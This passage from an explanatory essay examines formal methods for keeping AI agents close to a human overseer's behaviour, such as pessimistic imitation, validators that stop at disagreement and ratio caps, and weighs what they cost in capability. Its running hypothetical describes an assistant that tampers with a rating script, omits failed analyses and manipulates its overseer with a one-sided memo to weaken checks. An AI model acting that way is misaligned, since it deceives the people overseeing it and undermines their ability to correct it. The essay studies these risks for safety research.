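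Wrong models are much less harmful under this rule. A model that predicts the overseer will suddenly start seeking reward may well be credible, but it can only lower the imitator's probabilities, so it can't allow any action that the true model rules out.

The drawback is that there may be no policy close to the pessimistic imitator. In the example, even the closest policy that always acts without help diverges from it by −ln 0.7, or 0.36 nats, so a budget of 4.6 nats would cover only 12 such decisions. In the extreme case, every action has zero probability under at least one model, and every policy is infinitely far from the imitator. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the agent refuse to act. Designers could encourage it to act whenever its budget allows by giving an unfinished task a reward of zero.

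### Guarantees and their assumptions

All of this depends on the true model staying among those the imitator keeps. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that it always does with probability at least 1 − α/*w*, where *w* is the true model's initial weight. If *w* is one in a million and α is one in a hundred million, the probability is at least 99%.

A model with a weight of at least α always passes the test in step 1, because the models' combined weight can't exceed 1. The true model's weight could fall below α only if the overseer's choices happened to fit other models much better than the true one. If the true model starts with weight *w*, a standard result in probability shows that the chance of its weight ever falling to α is at most α/*w*.

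The second guarantee is that requests for help become rare. Let θ be the probability of asking at a given step, and |*A*| the number of actions. The expected sum of θ³ over the imitator's whole life is at most

|*A*| × (24/*w* + 12)/α³.

Because the sum is finite, θ must shrink towards zero, but the imitator may still ask infinitely often. If it asked with probability 1/√*t* at step *t*, the sum of the cubes would be about 2.6, yet it would ask about 200 times in the first 10,000 steps.

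The number of requests also affects safety. At any step, the imitator's overall probability of an action, counting the overseer's answers, is at most 1 + θ times the overseer's. This limit is tight for one step, but the factors multiply over successive steps. If the disagreement about the script recurred ten times and the models never improved, the script would be restored all ten times with probability 12%, compared with 3% for the overseer alone. So a long sequence of choices can become much more likely than it should be unless the requests die away.

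Cohen, Hutter and Nanda use the bound on requests to prove that any event that is extremely unlikely under the overseer is also unlikely under the imitator. They assume that the environment responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it, and that the overseer's behaviour doesn't depend on who made the earlier choices.

In practice, the theorem's bounds are useful only for things the overseer would never do. For example, suppose the true model starts with half of the total weight, α is 0.005 and there are only three actions. Over 500 steps, the bound on an event's probability drops below 1% only if the overseer's probability of causing it is less than about 1 in 10^143,000.

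The method worked far better in a toy example than the theory requires. The overseer recommends restaurants to three clients of a travel agency by choosing four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. The imitator considers about half a million models of these choices. A client leaves if the recommendations start to fit some other pattern of tastes 100 times better than the client's own. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help 487 times on average, or for about 4% of the recommendations, and no client left. If the models started with equal weights, the theorem's bound would be about 2 × 10⁵⁰. However, the example is very favourable because one of the models matches the overseer exactly.

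A reader of Cohen's post about this work, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, described a case in which the imitator would need a huge number of requests. In this case, each wrong model disagrees with the overseer on only one decision, and that decision is different for each model. The imitator has to ask every time and may rule out only one model per request, so with a million models it could need a million requests. Cohen agreed that the number of requests can grow in proportion to 1/*w* and said that the proven bound was even worse.

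Cohen replied that such a case was implausible, at least early on, because most wrong models would fail quickly. If each request eliminated half the remaining weight, about 20 requests would be enough to narrow a million equally weighted models down to one. This argument is reasonable for models that are wrong by accident, but less reassuring about the reader's main concern, models that predict the overseer perfectly until an error would do the most damage. The risk from those models depends on their combined weight compared with the true model's, which nobody in the discussion knew how to estimate.

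The true model also has to be on the list. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call this infeasible in many settings, since no program will match a person exactly. They think it plausible that a close enough approximation would also keep bad events unlikely, but they have not proved it.

### An agent that respects precedent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, had earlier applied the same caution to an agent's beliefs about the world. Their agent seeks reward rather than imitating anyone. It has a list of world-models, which predict its observations and rewards. Starting with the most likely, it selects enough models to cover a chosen fraction of the total probability, such as 95%. It scores each plan by its expected reward under whichever selected model is least favourable to that plan, then follows the plan with the highest score.

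Such an agent would hardly ever try anything new, so it sometimes hands a decision to the overseer. At each step, it draws one world-model and one model of the overseer at random, in proportion to their weights, and calculates how much reward the overseer would collect if both were true. It hands over the decision if that reward exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst-case reward of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the overseer and that its probability of handing over shrinks to zero, but they give no bound on how long this takes.

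Their main safety result is that if an event has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the one to cause it. This holds for any event that a program could recognise from the agent's history within a set limit on computing time and memory.

One of the world-models matches the real world exactly until somebody first edits the rating form, after which all rewards are zero forever. Observations made before that edit cannot distinguish this model from the true one. As long as the agent considers this model, any plan that includes an edit has a worst case of zero. The agent will prefer a plan with a better worst case, or hand the decision to the overseer if there is none.

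Cohen and colleagues' theorem about switching to reward-seeking relies on similar far-fetched models to permit the agent's actions. Here, such models rule actions out because the agent considers the worst case.

The probability that the agent breaks the precedent is at most

(1 − fraction of the weight considered)/(initial weight of the zero-reward model).

If the zero-reward model starts with a weight of one in a million, the agent must consider models that hold 99.999999% of the total weight to keep this probability below 1%. Nobody has to describe the event to the agent or even think of it in advance, which is a major advantage over a list of forbidden actions.

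The theorem doesn't distinguish harmful events from harmless ones. The first report on a new subject is also unprecedented, so an agent pessimistic enough to leave the form alone may ask for help before writing that report. The protection also depends on what has already happened. If the overseer had once edited the form to correct a typing error, another edit would not be unprecedented, though a narrower event, such as an edit that raises a low score, still could be.

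A pessimistic agent can still do better than imitate its overseer. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the overseer flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and another worth ½. However pessimistic the agent is, in the long run it chooses the better action more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter also prove that, as the fraction considered approaches 1, the agent becomes almost certain never to take an action that the overseer would never take. This assumes that a program can identify such actions within the computing limits. The result is close to a support constraint, which was the aim of the original proposal.

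### Ensembles and their shared blind spots

Nobody can run either agent as defined, except with very simple sets of models, because each has to calculate with every model in an enormous class. The obvious substitute is an ensemble of a few trained networks. Cohen and colleagues think this may be a step in the right direction, but where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse it without a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant explanation of the data.

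In the rating script example, if the ensemble lacks the third model, the lowest probability for rewriting the script is 0.05 instead of 0. An agent that always rewrites the script then has a divergence from the imitator of 3 nats instead of infinity, which a modest budget would allow. Networks trained on the same record can easily miss the same possibility, and their predictions will then agree and not trigger a request for help.

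*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar minimum to language models. Its method, PEPO, splits a set of human preference judgments into parts and trains one version of a model on each. PEPO then scores each response by the lowest probability that any version gives it, after a correction that makes the versions comparable. PEPO did better than the standard method it modifies on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and also performed well on one with 34 billion.

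PEPO never asks for help, because it rescales the lowest probabilities so that they add up to 1. Without the correction, it would turn (0.6, 0.1, 0) into about (0.86, 0.14, 0). But its exact sampling method slows down when the versions disagree. It draws a response from one version and accepts it only some of the time, so it needs about 1.4 attempts on average if the lowest probabilities add up to 0.7, and 1,000 if they add up to 0.001. A developer could have the model ask for help after a maximum number of attempts. The versions would still share blind spots, because each is the same starting model with a small set of adjustments.

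### Stopping at the first disagreement

*Learning When to Stop* chooses more carefully which models to compare. Its algorithm, SeqRejectron, is for an agent that learns from an overseer in one environment and then works in another, where actions may have different effects. It needs a full record of the overseer's situations and actions in the first environment, but only the overseer's situations in the second. For example, a driving program might learn from cars that record every steering movement, then use dashcam videos from a new city.

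The simplest version assumes that the overseer always does the same thing in the same situation. It has three stages.

1. It finds all the candidate policies that match every recorded action and picks one to control the agent.
2. From the other matching policies, it selects a small set of validators. It uses the situations recorded in the new environment to find validators that depart from the agent's policy early.
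3. The agent acts as long as every validator would take the same action, and stops at the first disagreement.

The overseer's true policy is one of the matching policies, but nobody knows which. The agent is safe if some validator disagrees with it no later than the true policy does. To see why a few validators are enough, suppose someone draws *K* validators and one challenger at random from the same collection of policies. On any recording, each of the *K* + 1 policies is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the agent. The chance that the challenger disagrees before any validator does is therefore at most 1/(*K* + 1). A result from game theory then gives a way to choose validators that works about equally well against every possible challenger, including the true policy.

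The number of recordings needed doesn't depend directly on how long each one is, but it can still be large. With a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, the bounds require about 39,000 full recordings to keep the agent from stopping in more than 10% of episodes in the old environment. They require about 130,000 recordings of situations in the new environment to limit the extra cost before the agent stops there to 20% of the maximum. At one report a week, the 39,000 full recordings alone would take about 750 years.

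The problem is harder when the overseer's behaviour varies, because two models may differ slightly at every step without ever clearly disagreeing. In this case, SeqRejectron adds up the differences and stops when the total passes a threshold. Halving the permitted error multiplies the number of full recordings needed by up to 32 in the current analysis, and *Learning When to Stop* proves that no method of this type can avoid a factor of about 8. If no candidate matches the overseer exactly, the error also grows with the square root of the mismatch, so a candidate that departs from the overseer in 1% of episodes could add an error of around 10%.

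The only experiment used a simulated lunar lander. The agent learned in still air, then had to land in wind after a stronger initial push. The researchers replaced the full selection procedure with a simpler one that picked three validators, and used 30 recordings from each environment. With a suitable threshold, the agent rarely handed over control in still air but often did so in wind, and it scored better than an agent that never handed over control. Adding more validators soon made little difference.

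In this experiment, the overseer took over after the agent stopped. The theory also covers such handovers and limits the loss over the whole episode. That is a stronger assurance than good behaviour up to the stopping point, because it means the agent is unlikely to have created a situation from which the overseer can't recover.

SeqRejectron is a limited repair to premise 3 because it needs records from the new environment. A laboratory could spend a few months recording how its overseer uses a new computer before the assistant takes over, but it can't record how the overseer responds to something that has never happened. There is also no general limit on how often the agent stops in the new environment, and if the change is large enough, the agent may stop every time.

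### Setting the limit from measured violations

A designer can also avoid guessing how far an agent may safely depart from familiar behaviour. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start with a safe policy that breaks a given rule no more often than the user will tolerate, and with a second policy trained for high reward. They combine the two by giving each action a probability proportional to the smaller of

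its probability under the trained policy, and *c* × its probability under the safe policy.

As *c* increases, the resulting policy shifts from nearly the safe policy to nearly the trained policy. The method is a form of ratio cap and sets *c* using the safe policy's record.

Suppose a safe policy leaves out a failed analysis 2% of the time, as the laboratory's overseer does, while the trained assistant would do so 90% of the time. With *c* = 0.2, the two numbers are 0.004 for omitting the failure and 0.1 for reporting it, so the combined policy omits it 3.8% of the time. With *c* = 0.3, it omits the failure 5.7% of the time. If the laboratory will tolerate 5%, *c* should be about 0.26.

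Nobody knows in advance which actions break the rule, so the method estimates the violation rate for each value of *c* by giving more weight to recorded actions that the combined policy would take more often. It then adds an allowance in case the next action is as bad as possible. It starts with the strictest limit and loosens it until the estimate exceeds the tolerance, because simply picking the least restricted policy that looked safe would favour policies whose risk the data happened to understate.

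Prinster and colleagues prove that the average violation rate stays within the tolerance, plus a small term that depends on how much *c* would change if one recorded case were different. Their proof requires exact weights, which require too much computation, so they use approximations in their experiments.

In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in a task that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without the limit, over 80% of its proposals soon broke the task's rules. With the limit, the violation rate stayed under control and the proposals still improved. When the tolerance for violations was above 60%, results were slightly better than with no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. In another experiment, a program that chose which data to learn from kept to a tolerance of 20%, and in some cases its predictions were more accurate than without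 the limit.

These tolerances are far too high for tampering, where one violation may be enough. The guarantee also holds only on average across situations, so an assistant that always manipulated its overseer in a few rare situations could stay within a tolerance of 5%, much like the chatbots that targeted 2% of their users. The guarantee also assumes that the mix of situations stays stable.

The method's advantage for premise 3 is that it needs no accurate model of a person. It requires exact action probabilities, which no human can supply, so the safe policy would normally be a trained model. Designers would measure how often that model breaks the rules instead of assuming that it resembles the overseer. But somebody has to recognise the violations. If a misleading report deceives the person checking it, they will record it as harmless, and the method will set *c* too high.

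### Rare lapses and unreliable answers

An agent could know the overseer's behaviour exactly and still be unsafe. Cohen asked Kosoy about a trap that the overseer has a one-in-a-billion chance of entering, and Kosoy confirmed that the delegating agent in the 2019 paper could enter it with any probability. Kosoy thought it would be straightforward to account for lapses that are much rarer than the overseer's good choices.

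The pessimistic imitator handles this better because it takes an action on its own no more often than the overseer would. Even counting the overseer's answers when it asks for help, the probability of an action at each step is at most twice what it would be if the overseer were acting alone. Designers also don't need to know how rare the traps are, since α depends only on the true model's initial weight.

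Some of this protection disappears when a reward maximiser uses the imitator as its base policy. A KL budget of 21 nats measured from a perfect imitator would let the agent enter the one-in-a-billion trap every time. A ratio cap with *q* = 0.01 would limit the probability of entering it to one in ten million. The pessimistic imitator therefore seems to work better with a ratio cap than with the KL budget that Cohen and colleagues propose.

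A manipulated overseer is a harder problem, because all the methods in which the agent asks for help treat the answer as safe. Cohen and Hutter's theorem explicitly excludes events that the overseer causes after the agent hands over a decision. A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* sketched a more efficient way to decide when to ask. It assumes that asking can't make safe behaviour unsafe, which the commenter said "can and should be questioned".

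Suppose the assistant's one-sided memo has already persuaded the overseer to drop the Thursday check. When the rating script fails, the assistant asks what to do, and the overseer, who no longer compares results with the raw data, tells it to write a simpler script that accepts the assistant's own summary. The assistant does so and treats the answer as evidence of how the overseer normally behaves. After a few such answers, its models all classify rewriting the script as acceptable, so it no longer needs to ask.

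Kosoy's theorem avoids this by starting with a reliable overseer and ensuring that no permitted action corrupts a reliable overseer. The same argument could support the pessimistic imitator, but only with premises 1 and 2 as well as premise 3. Asking for help can correct the agent's mistaken model of a sound overseer, but it can't repair the overseer's judgment once the agent has damaged it through permitted actions.

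Waiting for an answer can also do harm. Another participant in the discussion worried that many cautious systems might meet the same new situation and all stop at once, when people most needed them. An agent that stops halfway through moving the laboratory's data may leave the data in a worse state than if it had finished or never started. Cohen and Hutter point out that even an overseer whom we would trust never to start a disastrous sequence of actions may fail to recognise one. Handing over earlier would help, as would sending some requests to a person who has never read the assistant's reports. But that person might have good reasons to choose differently from the usual overseer, and the assistant would have to learn to predict both.

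## What the restriction costs in capability

An agent that asks for help whenever its models disagree may be safe and still get little done. Whether the permitted actions are useful enough (Premise 4) depends on whether the task needs ordinary steps done reliably or a step that people would almost never take.

### The best human choice every time

The optimistic case comes from the motorway drivers that Singh and colleagues describe. An agent that did what the best driver would do in each situation would be better overall than any driver in the record, using only actions that at least one of them took.

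Consistency alone can make a restricted agent much more capable than its overseer. Suppose a task takes 20 decisions, and the overseer makes the best choice 90% of the time at each one. The overseer will complete the whole task without a mistake in only about 12% of attempts (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). An agent that recognises the best choice can make it every time.

Pooling several overseers adds capability. If one member of the laboratory is good at statistics, another at programming and a third at writing, an agent could use each person's methods where they work best. But it could also copy any of their bad habits. If one person in a hundred routinely adjusts their own ratings, that action has a probability of about 1 in 100 in the pooled record, compared with 1 in 100,000 for the original overseer.

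The restriction doesn't hold an agent to human level. Cohen and colleagues expect their scheme to be decently superhuman, based on judgement rather than measurement, but they say they have no roadmap to "A+ performance".

### Moves that people hardly ever make

The best-known example of what an agent might lose comes from the board game Go. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game surprised commentators, and Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. The restrictions defined earlier would have treated that move very differently from one another.

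| Restriction on the move | Highest permitted probability of move 37 |
|---|---|
| Support above 0.01 | 0 |
| Ratio cap, *q* = 0.01 | 0.01 |
| KL budget of 4.6 nats, all used here | about 0.57 |
| Ratio cap, *q* = 0.0001 | 1 |

We can't tell from one move how much weaker a restricted AlphaGo would have been. A fairly loose limit would also have allowed the move, since a chance of 1 in 10,000 is not that small.

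Early versions of AlphaGo learned to imitate 100,000 games by strong amateurs before improving through play against themselves. According to Quanta Magazine (2017), AlphaGo Zero started with no human games and needed three days to find strategies that people had not discovered in thousands of years. It then won all 100 games against its predecessor, as Scientific American reported. Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero* that doing without human data is useful more generally because, for some problems, such data is too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable.

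The losing program had also trained by self-play and was free to make moves humans would not, so the score of 100 to 0 does not measure how much capability the restriction removes. Still, limiting a program to moves that human players might make would have made it hard to find strategies those players had never thought of. Go is also an unusually safe setting for unrestricted search, because the rules determine the winner and no move can change them.

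### The price of one unlikely output

Suppose the overseer would produce the best plan for some task with probability 10⁻⁹. A quantilizer can produce that plan at most 10⁻⁹/*q* of the time, so it can do so reliably only if *q* is about 10⁻⁹. Its expected harm is limited to 1/*q* times the overseer's, which at that value of *q* is a billion times as much. The last column below gives the highest tampering rate the overseer can have if the agent's rate is to stay under 1 in 1,000.

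| *q* | Highest probability of the plan | Limit on harm, as a multiple of the overseer's | Overseer's tampering must be rarer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ | 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 1 million | 1 in a billion |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 | 1 billion | 1 in a trillion |

Nobody could confirm the figure in the bottom row by watching people. To be 95% confident that something happens less than once in a trillion cases, an observer would have to watch about three trillion cases without seeing it happen. A million overseers each writing one report a week would take about 58,000 years to produce that many.

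The bound is a worst case. An agent with a tiny *q* may do no harm if harmful plans score badly, but tampering is a concern because it scores well.

Making many attempts with a stricter limit doesn't avoid the problem. With *q* = 10⁻⁶, the agent would produce the plan about once in 1,000 attempts. But on each attempt it could be up to a million times as likely to tamper as the overseer, so over 1,000 attempts the expected amount of tampering could again be a billion times the overseer's rate for one attempt. Repeated attempts are safer if they are only proposals and a reliable check discards the bad ones before anybody acts on them, but much of the protection then comes from the check.

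Limiting each step separately seems to sacrifice less capability, since a threshold of 0.01 would permit a plan made of nine steps that each have a one-in-ten probability, but it also allowed the report with ten slanted choices.

### Does training take language models beyond their base model?

The best evidence on how often useful work depends on such unlikely outputs comes from a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program grades a language model's answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and coding. If RLVR mostly makes a model more likely to give right answers that it already gave occasionally, then limiting an agent to outputs the base model might give would sacrifice little capability. The loss could be large if training produces answers that the base model would practically never give.

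Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They measured pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

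Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while lowering it over many attempts. Suppose a base model solves an easier problem 30% of the time and a harder one 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and zero. Average success on a single attempt rises from 15.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, the base model is almost sure to solve the easier one and has a 92% chance of solving the harder one, for an average of 96%. The trained model averages only 50%, because it never solves the harder problem.

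Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind some of the rarest successes. On a set of school-level problems, the base model found at least one valid solution to 24 of the 25 hardest questions it got right. The base model also gave a high probability to the trained model's answers, although that test covered only two problems.

In 2025, Nvidia researchers published a method called ProRL to try to get past this limit by training for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. They argued that it expanded what a model could solve. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), including several of ProRL's developers, then tested this claim question by question in *The Invisible Leash?*. They gave the original 1.5-billion-parameter model and the second release of its ProRL version the same number of attempts, from about 1,000 to 16,000 depending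 on the benchmark.

| Solved at least once by | Mathematics questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 1,349 | 1,039 |
| Only the ProRL model | 9 | 39 |
| Only the original model | 62 | 113 |
| Neither | 127 | 666 |

After training, the model therefore solved 48 new questions but no longer solved 175 that it had solved before. It also became much more reliable on questions it could already solve. On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL succeeded 96% of the time on the first attempt, compared with 12% for the original model, but both solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts. On a few other kinds of puzzle, ProRL stayed ahead at every number of attempts that Wu and colleagues tried, so some of the expansion seems real.

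The original model might still have had a small chance of success in the cases counted as "only the ProRL model". If a model fails 8,192 times in a row, we can be 95% confident that its chance of success is below about 1 in 2,700, but it could still be 1 in 10,000, like the probability of move 37. Wu and colleagues also point out that a checker that occasionally accepts a wrong answer can distort the counts over thousands of attempts.

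Research in 2026 has not settled whether training gives models new abilities or only sharpens existing ones. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that training makes some previously unsolved problems solvable, but that losses on other problems increasingly cancel the gain. Training only on problems where all eight attempts had failed raised the total number of solvable problems above the base model's. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that models learn to combine steps they could already do into solutions that the base model lacked. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that had no measurable role early in training and a clear one by the end. By contrast, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes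 a model's outputs but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), suggests that both views may be right about different tasks, because training sharpens what a model can already do and may also produce new behaviour on problems just at the edge of its ability.

This is fairly encouraging for premise 4. The models that Yue et al. and Wu et al. tested could already do most of what training achieved, at probabilities of perhaps one in several thousand, so a loose limit on whole answers would have kept most of the benefit. But those models were small, and the results may not hold for much stronger systems that train for longer.

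Good demonstrations may also reduce the loss of capability. Wu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to ordinary training on worked examples, using the same starting model and problems. The worked examples maintained or increased the number of questions solved on all six benchmarks, while RLVR reduced it on four. Designers could similarly add demonstrations to widen what an agent may do without loosening the limit itself.

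### Support that is wide enough to help may be too wide to protect

A base model could produce a great deal that the laboratory's overseer never would, because it has learned from text by a huge number of people, including fraudsters, propagandists and malware authors. This variety is also one reason the model can solve so many problems when it has thousands of attempts.

Wu and colleagues note that the usual formula for turning a language model's scores into probabilities gives every possible token, and therefore every finite text, a probability above zero. Strictly speaking, then, every finite text is in the model's support. Yue and colleagues similarly note, about pass@*k*, that with an astronomical number of attempts, even picking tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution. A strict support constraint would therefore rule out nothing, so it would neither reduce the agent's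 capability nor protect against tampering.

A threshold restores some protection, but it restricts useful and harmful actions alike. Suppose an excellent new analysis has a probability of 10⁻⁹ under the base model, and a script that quietly changes the ratings has a probability of 10⁻⁷. Any limit on whole outputs that is loose enough to allow the analysis also allows the script. The restriction works well only if useful outputs are generally more likely than harmful ones, and training on human text doesn't guarantee that.

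Developers already exclude unlikely tokens when sampling from a model. Yue and colleagues, for example, sampled only from the most likely tokens that together had 95% of the probability. This gives many tokens a probability of exactly zero, but because it works one token at a time, it does little to stop a harmful text made of ordinary words.

A narrower model, trained on one careful overseer, would protect better against tampering but limit the agent's capability more. It would also have much less data to learn from, so the errors in unfamiliar situations would return.

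### A formula that anyone could have written

A mathematical discovery from July 2026 shows how hard it is to avoid this dilemma. It concerns maps that take a point (*x*, *y*, *z*) to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in *x*, *y* and *z*. The Jacobian determinant of such a map describes how it stretches space around each point. If the determinant is a nonzero constant, the map never merges points that are very close together. The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, was that every such map has an inverse that is also a polynomial map.

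Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. Its three coordinates are

(1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*),

*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*),

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*.

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). The map therefore has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send that point back to all three. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, called this an "extremely quick verification". Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, had already confirmed the result with a proof-checking program.

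Finding the map was much harder than checking it. Tao calculated that 1,329 coefficients of the determinant must be zero for a map of this degree. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) compares this with the 360 coefficients that can be chosen freely. Tao therefore thought a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map.

Yet the formula has only about 60 symbols, all familiar to any algebra student. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* quotes a 2017 comment that "some smart undergraduate can simply write a formula" that disproves the conjecture. If a person writing down a candidate had a one-in-two chance of choosing each symbol, given the ones before, the probability of writing the whole formula would be about 1 in 10¹⁸. A threshold of 0.01 on each symbol would let an agent write the formula every time. A ratio cap with *q* = 0.01 on the whole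 formula would limit the agent's probability of writing it to about 1 in 10¹⁶.

These figures depend heavily on what counts as a step. Arno van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, who had worked on the problem since 1985, showed how a person could have found essentially the same map. If one coordinate of a map can be factorised, no polynomial map can reverse it. Van den Essen therefore started with a simple polynomial of this kind, *x* + *x*²*y*, and extended it to

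*x* + *x*²*y* + *x*³*z* = *x*(1 + *xy* + *x*²*z*).

He assumed that the other two coordinates contained *z* only to the first power. Then he worked through the determinant, making the *z*² terms vanish, then the *z* terms, and finally making the remainder constant. Whenever he had a choice, he took the simplest and most likely option. If we count this as a dozen choices and give an expert a one-in-six chance of making each one, the probability of the whole route is about 1 in 2 billion. This is about 500 million times higher than the estimate based on symbols.

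Van den Essen had the advantage of hindsight. A former student's remark about Alpöge's map suggested the starting point, and he had at first thought that extending *x* + *x*²*y* was too much to hope for. One in six is therefore probably too high. Still, his reconstruction supports Kosoy's idea of requiring reasoning that the overseer could have written, since here a very unlikely result follows from steps an expert can understand. We can't tell from it whether Fable took a similar route, and Alpöge's prompts and the model's output were not public when Monash Lens wrote about the discovery.

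A command to overwrite the rating form can be shorter than this formula and use only characters the overseer types every day. Limiting the agent to symbols the overseer might type would therefore allow both the formula and the command. Limiting it to whole texts the overseer might type could well block the formula and allow the command, because short commands that overwrite files are common.

The two differ because nothing an agent writes can change the determinant of a given map. For problems like this, designers could let an agent search freely inside a sealed computer and release only answers that pass an independent check. This might work for much of mathematics. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (2026) reports more than 15 counterexamples found with GPT Pro in a year, and lists ten notable conjectures that AI disproved in 2026. But it also mentions an attempted disproof of the Connes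 rigidity conjecture that apparently fails because the AI used an object the conjecture doesn't cover. Mistakes like that are harder to spot than a wrong determinant, and a status report on a week of laboratory work is even harder to check.

Once people have understood a surprising result and written about it, its methods become part of what an overseer might do, so a restricted agent could then use them. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* cites a report that tens of follow-up papers on the counterexample appeared within a week. In mathematics, the restriction might therefore sometimes delay an agent's use of a discovery rather than prevent it, provided that somebody else makes the discovery first.

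### The cost of asking for help

An agent that asks for help can do things it is not sure the overseer would do, but every request takes time. If the agent asks with probability 2% at each step, the chance that it finishes a 200-step task without asking is 0.98²⁰⁰, or less than 2%.

| Chance of asking at each step | Finishes 200 steps without asking | Average number of requests |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8% | 4 |
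| 0.5% | 37% | 1 |
| 0.1% | 82% | 0.2 |
| 0.01% | 98% | 0.02 |

An agent that has to ask its overseer four questions during a job may lose little time if somebody answers within minutes. If it works overnight and the overseer only sees its questions in the morning, a job of a few hours could take most of a week. The overseer's time also limits how many agents one person can oversee. An agent that takes a step every minute and asks about 2% of its steps has a question about every 50 minutes. If each answer takes five minutes, ten such agents would keep the overseer busy all day.

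Longer tasks would mean more requests to the overseer. Anthropic reports that an unreleased version of Claude found a new lower bound in work on the Riemann hypothesis, using 31 million output tokens over two sessions. If every 1,000 tokens counts as a step and 2% of steps require a request, the model would have made about 620 requests. Jarred Sumner, the staff member who set the model to work, was not a mathematician, so he could hardly have answered questions about which line of proof to follow. An overseer with the right expertise would have cost more and might not have been available.

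Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the continuing need for human oversight may be a significant drawback, even if requests to the overseer eventually become rare. The decline in requests should help most with repetitive work, where the agent soon learns what the overseer does. In research, new situations keep arising, and the agent's models of the overseer are most likely to differ in their predictions about steps nobody has tried.

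Having the agent ask its overseer what to do also doesn't recover the lost capability. DeepMind estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play AlphaGo's move 37, so if AlphaGo had asked a human, the answer would almost certainly have been a different move. An agent could do better by proposing its own idea and explaining it, but then it is seeking approval, which gives it opportunities to persuade the overseer.

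### Who would accept these costs?

There is little direct evidence about which developers would use a strict version of the restriction. Cohen and colleagues say no leading language model is trained the way they propose, and they hope their work will motivate a major industry effort to produce one.

Some researchers have dropped or loosened much weaker limits, which gives some indication of how much this restriction would reduce capability. When Yue and colleagues compared training algorithms, they left out the KL penalty to avoid constraining what the model learned, and said that two earlier projects, DAPO and Oat-Zero, had done the same. ProRL kept a KL penalty, but its developers replaced the reference model from time to time with a recent version of the model in training. The penalty then measures how far the model has moved since the last replacement, not since the start of training.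 Replacing the reference this way would make the restriction almost worthless as a safeguard. With a ratio cap of *q* = 0.01 and ten replacements, an action could end up 100¹⁰ times as likely as it was at the start, as long as its probability stayed below 1.

These researchers were trying to make models better at mathematics and code, with programs marking the answers, so they had little reason to worry about manipulation. Their choices show that developers readily loosen a limit when its only visible effect is to slow learning, which may also be the only visible effect of a safeguard that works. The choices are not evidence that the researchers would drop a limit they believed was preventing a disaster.

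Competition would add to the pressure to loosen the restriction. A company that restricts its agents bears all of the slower work and missed discoveries, while its rivals share the benefit if a disaster is avoided. Customers can see that an agent stops to ask questions, but not that it would otherwise have manipulated them. A mild limit might survive because its effect on capability is hard to notice. Yue and colleagues found that a small KL penalty left a model's success rate on a single attempt about the same, and lowered it only when the model had many attempts. But a penalty that small would give little protection against tampering.

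The restriction is probably easiest to accept for routine work where mistakes are expensive, such as keeping records or preparing accounts. People already know how to do this work well, so an agent can be very useful without inventing anything, and it should soon need to ask few questions. A company trying to be first with a new drug or a faster chip would lose much more under the restriction.

Designers could also apply a strict limit only to actions that affect oversight. The research assistant would need to stay close to the overseer's habits when it touched the rating form, the script or the raw data, but could try any analysis. This would sacrifice much less capability, but somebody would have to list everything that affects oversight. The limit would therefore lose one of the main attractions of the quantilizer's bound, which covers kinds of harm that nobody thought of. The list might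 easily omit the memo that persuaded the overseer to drop the Thursday check.
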